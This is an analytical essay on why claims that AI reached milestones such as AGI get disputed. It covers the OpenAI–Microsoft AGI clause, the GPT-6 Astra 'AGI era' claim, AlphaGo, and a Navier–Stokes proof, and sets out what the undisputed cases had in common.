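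Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) raises the main objection, which is that OpenAI chose and defined the target, then measured and graded its own performance, and outsiders can't check the work. The article accepts that the figures are probably accurate. OpenAI's claim stands because no one else has the data or the authority to overrule it.

The 2028 goal could cause a similar dispute. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* reports that Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, plan to "define what that means" when the time comes. Developers can fit a definition to a system that already exists, so even honest ones will find it hard to show that they would have admitted missing the goal.

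### A contract that depended on AGI

For almost seven years, part of OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft depended on when AI reached AGI. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license it some "pre-AGI technologies". OpenAI's board could cut off Microsoft's access to later technology if it decided that AI had reached AGI. The Information reports that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about this at the time, because industry insiders regarded AGI as a fantasy.

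The clause became more important as models improved. Under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems had the "ability to generate" the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces this condition to documents that The Information obtained. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes it as an addition to the older requirement that AI outperform humans at most commercially valuable work.

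Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but this condition was still hard to apply because someone would have had to judge a system's ability to generate profits before it had earned them. The measure was also only loosely connected to AGI. A narrow product might make $100 billion from advertising, and a system as capable as any human might never make that much if its owner gave it away.

In 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft still could not agree what AGI meant in their contract, and OpenAI's executives thought they were close to declaring it, according to press reports summarized in Slashdot's *What is AGI?*. Until then OpenAI alone could declare AGI, according to Nolan (2025), in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, and Microsoft reportedly feared that it would do so too early. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had dismissed any company's claim to have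 reached an AGI milestone as "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). Verification would end OpenAI's duty to share revenue with Microsoft. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end upon verification or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft had one to resist, so a neutral panel made sense.

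But the companies named no panel members and published no criteria, as The Decoder complained. They said in a joint statement in February 2026 that their contractual definition had not changed, so they did have one. If that definition was still vague, the experts would have had to decide what the threshold was as well as whether a model had met it.

| Agreement | What could end some rights or payments | Who decides |
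|---|---|---|
| 2019 | AGI | OpenAI's board |
| 2023 | AGI, including the ability to generate about $100 billion in profits | OpenAI |
| October 2025 | AGI or, for some rights, a fixed date | OpenAI declares, and an expert panel verifies |
| April 2026 | Fixed dates | Nobody needs to |

The panel's role lasted about six months. Microsoft (2026) announced in April that its license would run through 2032 and that OpenAI's payments, subject to a total cap, would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause was no longer in effect. The companies may have had many commercial reasons for the change, and Microsoft emphasized greater predictability. Fixed dates are more predictable, but they don't serve the clause's original purpose of treating AGI differently from ordinary products.

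### The claim that AGI arrived with Astra

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed journalists to the "AGI era" at the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Huxiu reports that when a journalist asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that AGI was no longer tied to the Microsoft agreement and was now more of a mission or spiritual concept. Under the October 2025 terms, the expert panel would have had to check a formal declaration, but by the time of the launch Brockman could say that AGI had probably arrived without triggering a review.

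A few days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society notes that neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Other OpenAI leaders gave different answers at about the same time. According to Huxiu, Altman thought the company was not quite there but would have an internal system worth calling AGI by the end of the year, while its chief research officer, Mark Chen, put progress at 80 percent.

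The AGI Society compared Astra's results with many tests that researchers have proposed since Turing. It found strong evidence on some dimensions, such as a score of 97.6 percent on a very hard set of mathematics problems. Scores were much lower on others, including 41.4 percent on a test of automating office work. For some tests, including Turing's, the evidence came from earlier GPT models. The Society also warned against combining the achievements of different systems. For example, a more capable internal model found OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra only helped to formalize and check it.

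The sceptics had different objections. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), the computer scientist Toby Walsh doubted that Astra met the demanding standard of matching all human cognitive abilities, and expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation, argued that there was no definition stable enough to judge the claim. Testing Astra on things an eight-year-old can do would help resolve Walsh's objection but not Johnson's, because she denied that there was an agreed standard to apply.

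ARC Prize also declined to call Astra AGI, although the model had nearly solved the group's puzzle test using OpenAI's own software. The dispute remains unsettled. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* recalls that Altman predicted such disagreement in 2024, when he told an interviewer that they would probably not agree on even the year AGI arrived.

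### Milestones that hardly anyone disputed

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Both sides had agreed on the rules and time limits beforehand. AlphaGo won 4–1. Lee, who had the most reason to dispute the result, conceded it by resigning each of the four games he lost.

People disagreed about how much the victory showed about intelligence, but that was separate from whether the program had won. In 2023 an amateur beat a later Go program in 14 of 15 games by exploiting a weakness. This would have counted against a claim that programs play better than people in every situation, but it did not change the result of the 2016 match.

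Mathematics offers an even stricter test. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a proof of any one of four statements about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Two of the statements say that a smooth flow can break down, and both allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof of a breakdown under such a force. The official wording had established 26 years earlier that a proof could use a force, even though a critic might object that this makes the problem too easy.

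The dispute was over credit. According to Live Science, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof of the harder case, in which there is no outside force. Neither the dispute nor the second proof casts doubt on the first proof's correctness. A correct proof is not enough to win the prize, however, because the institute's rules also require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

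Claims stated in precise mathematical language can still be disputed. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice-president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems. According to Huxiu, the mathematician who maintains the list of problems called this a serious misreading, because the model had found solutions that others had already published. OpenAI's post disappeared soon afterwards. When the company announced ten new solutions in August 2026, it included a 249-page manuscript and proofs that a computer could check.

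### Where the disagreements came from

The table sorts the cases by what seems to have been the main source of dispute, though several had more than one.

| Main source of dispute | Case | What people disputed | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the term | AGI with Astra, 2026 | Which standard applies, if any | Unresolved |
| Meaning of the term | OpenAI–Microsoft clause, 2019–2026 | What AGI meant, and who could declare it | The companies replaced it with dates |
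| Meaning of the term | GPT-5's ten problems, 2025 | Whether finding a published solution counts as solving | OpenAI withdrew the claim |
| Value near the cut-off | OpenAI's Olympiad gold, 2025 | Whether official markers would have taken off a point | Doubt faded after OpenAI published its proofs |
| Test conditions | Eugene Goostman, 2014 | The persona and the 30 percent bar | Researchers did not accept the pass |
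| Test conditions | GPT-4.5's Turing test, 2025 | The prompt, the short conversations and what a pass shows | No authority can settle it |
| Test conditions | Google DeepMind's Olympiad silver, 2024 | Extra time and human translation | The score stands, with those caveats |
| Test conditions | Metaculus' weak AGI question | Training data and the type of Turing test | A committee can vote |
| Lack of an agreed judge | OpenAI's research intern, 2026 | OpenAI's grading of its own system | It remains OpenAI's own claim |
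| Hardly any | AlphaGo, 2016 | Only what the win showed | Lee resigned the lost games |
| Hardly any | Google DeepMind's Olympiad gold, 2025 | Only the computing power behind it | Official markers confirmed the score |
| Hardly any | Navier–Stokes, 2026 | Only who deserved credit | A computer checked the proof |

Most of these disputes were about what to measure, how to test it or who should decide, so a more precise number would not have helped much. The sorites argument would lead one to expect disputes over values near the cut-off, and such a value was the main problem in only one of these cases, although Eugene Goostman also passed by a single judge. Anthropic's doubling threshold, with estimates just below 2, would be another example of a value near the cut-off.

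### Moved goalposts and poor tests

Another explanation is that sceptics who don't want to admit that machines are intelligent will reject any test once a machine passes it, in which case better wording wouldn't help. Musser describes how the field kept redefining the boundary of intelligence to exclude machines after programs won at chess and Go and chatbots became popular.

The reply is that a machine can pass a test in a way that shows the test was poor. AlphaGo showed that a machine could win at Go without being generally intelligent, so people who had expected otherwise had good reason to change their minds about the test. The Turing test is a similar case, because a model can do better on it by hiding some of its abilities. GPT-4.5 was instructed to have limited knowledge of the world in its successful persona, and Jones and Bergen found that questioners who identified the human by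 a lack of knowledge were often right.

One way to tell the two explanations apart is to check whether critics raised the objection before the machine passed. Jones and Bergen cite papers from 1964 and 1995 that argued the Turing test might be too easy because human judges are fallible. Those critics did not change their standard in response to a machine passing. Someone who accepted the test for decades and found fault with it only in 2025 would need to explain why they had not objected earlier. The new objection could still be correct, so its timing is evidence only about the critic's consistency.

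Developers can also redefine milestones, usually to make them easier to meet. Musser observes that AI companies, which want to reach AGI, now have an interest in collapsing the boundary between machine and human. OpenAI defined its "research intern" milestone in detail only when it announced that it had met it. This may have been an honest clarification, but outsiders have no earlier definition to compare it with.

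Disputes over milestones often confuse whether a system met the wording with whether the wording describes something that matters, and it helps to separate these questions when making policy. AlphaGo's critics could accept that it met a milestone as worded and still deny that the milestone mattered. Similarly, a company that discovers a flaw in its own threshold could act on the old wording for the current model and change it for the next one. That would prevent the company from using a good argument against the test as an excuse to ignore the result.

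### What the settled cases have in common

For each of the three milestones that caused hardly any dispute, people had specified in advance a result they could check without deciding what intelligence is. The developer also didn't decide alone whether the result had been achieved. AlphaGo's opponent resigned, the Olympiad's coordinators marked Google's answers, and a computer checked the Navier–Stokes proof. The milestones' names, such as "won a match against Lee Sedol", also implied little more than the tests could show. "Passed the Turing test", by contrast, suggests to many people that a machine can think.

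The two Olympiad golds of 2025 are the closest thing to a controlled comparison of independent and company-chosen graders. Google's and OpenAI's models attempted the same problems and got the same score, which was exactly the cut-off for gold. OpenAI chose its own graders, and its result met more doubt than Google's. This suggests that independent grading helps a result gain acceptance even when the standard is exact. But OpenAI had also annoyed people by announcing early, so the choice of graders may not explain the whole difference.

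The 2014 contest had 30 independent judges, but critics still rejected the result because they objected to the test. A precise number doesn't guarantee agreement either, as the $100 billion condition showed. Checkable results, agreed conditions and independent judges seem to work best together, though the sample has too few cases to separate their effects.

Twelve cases can't support much more than that. Even if half of all milestones with these features led to serious disputes, three chosen at random would all avoid them one time in eight. Nobody chose the twelve cases at random, either. The disputed ones are well known partly because people disputed them, while many dull milestones with loose wording may have passed without objection. OpenAI was involved in seven of the twelve, so several of the cases overlap.

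The settled cases come from games and mathematics, where results were easy to check long before AI. These milestones may have been precise because of their subjects rather than because they were well drafted. Policymakers who set a threshold for helping a novice build a weapon can appoint an independent judge and fix the conditions in advance, but they can't use a proof checker or the result of a game to decide whether a model has reached it.
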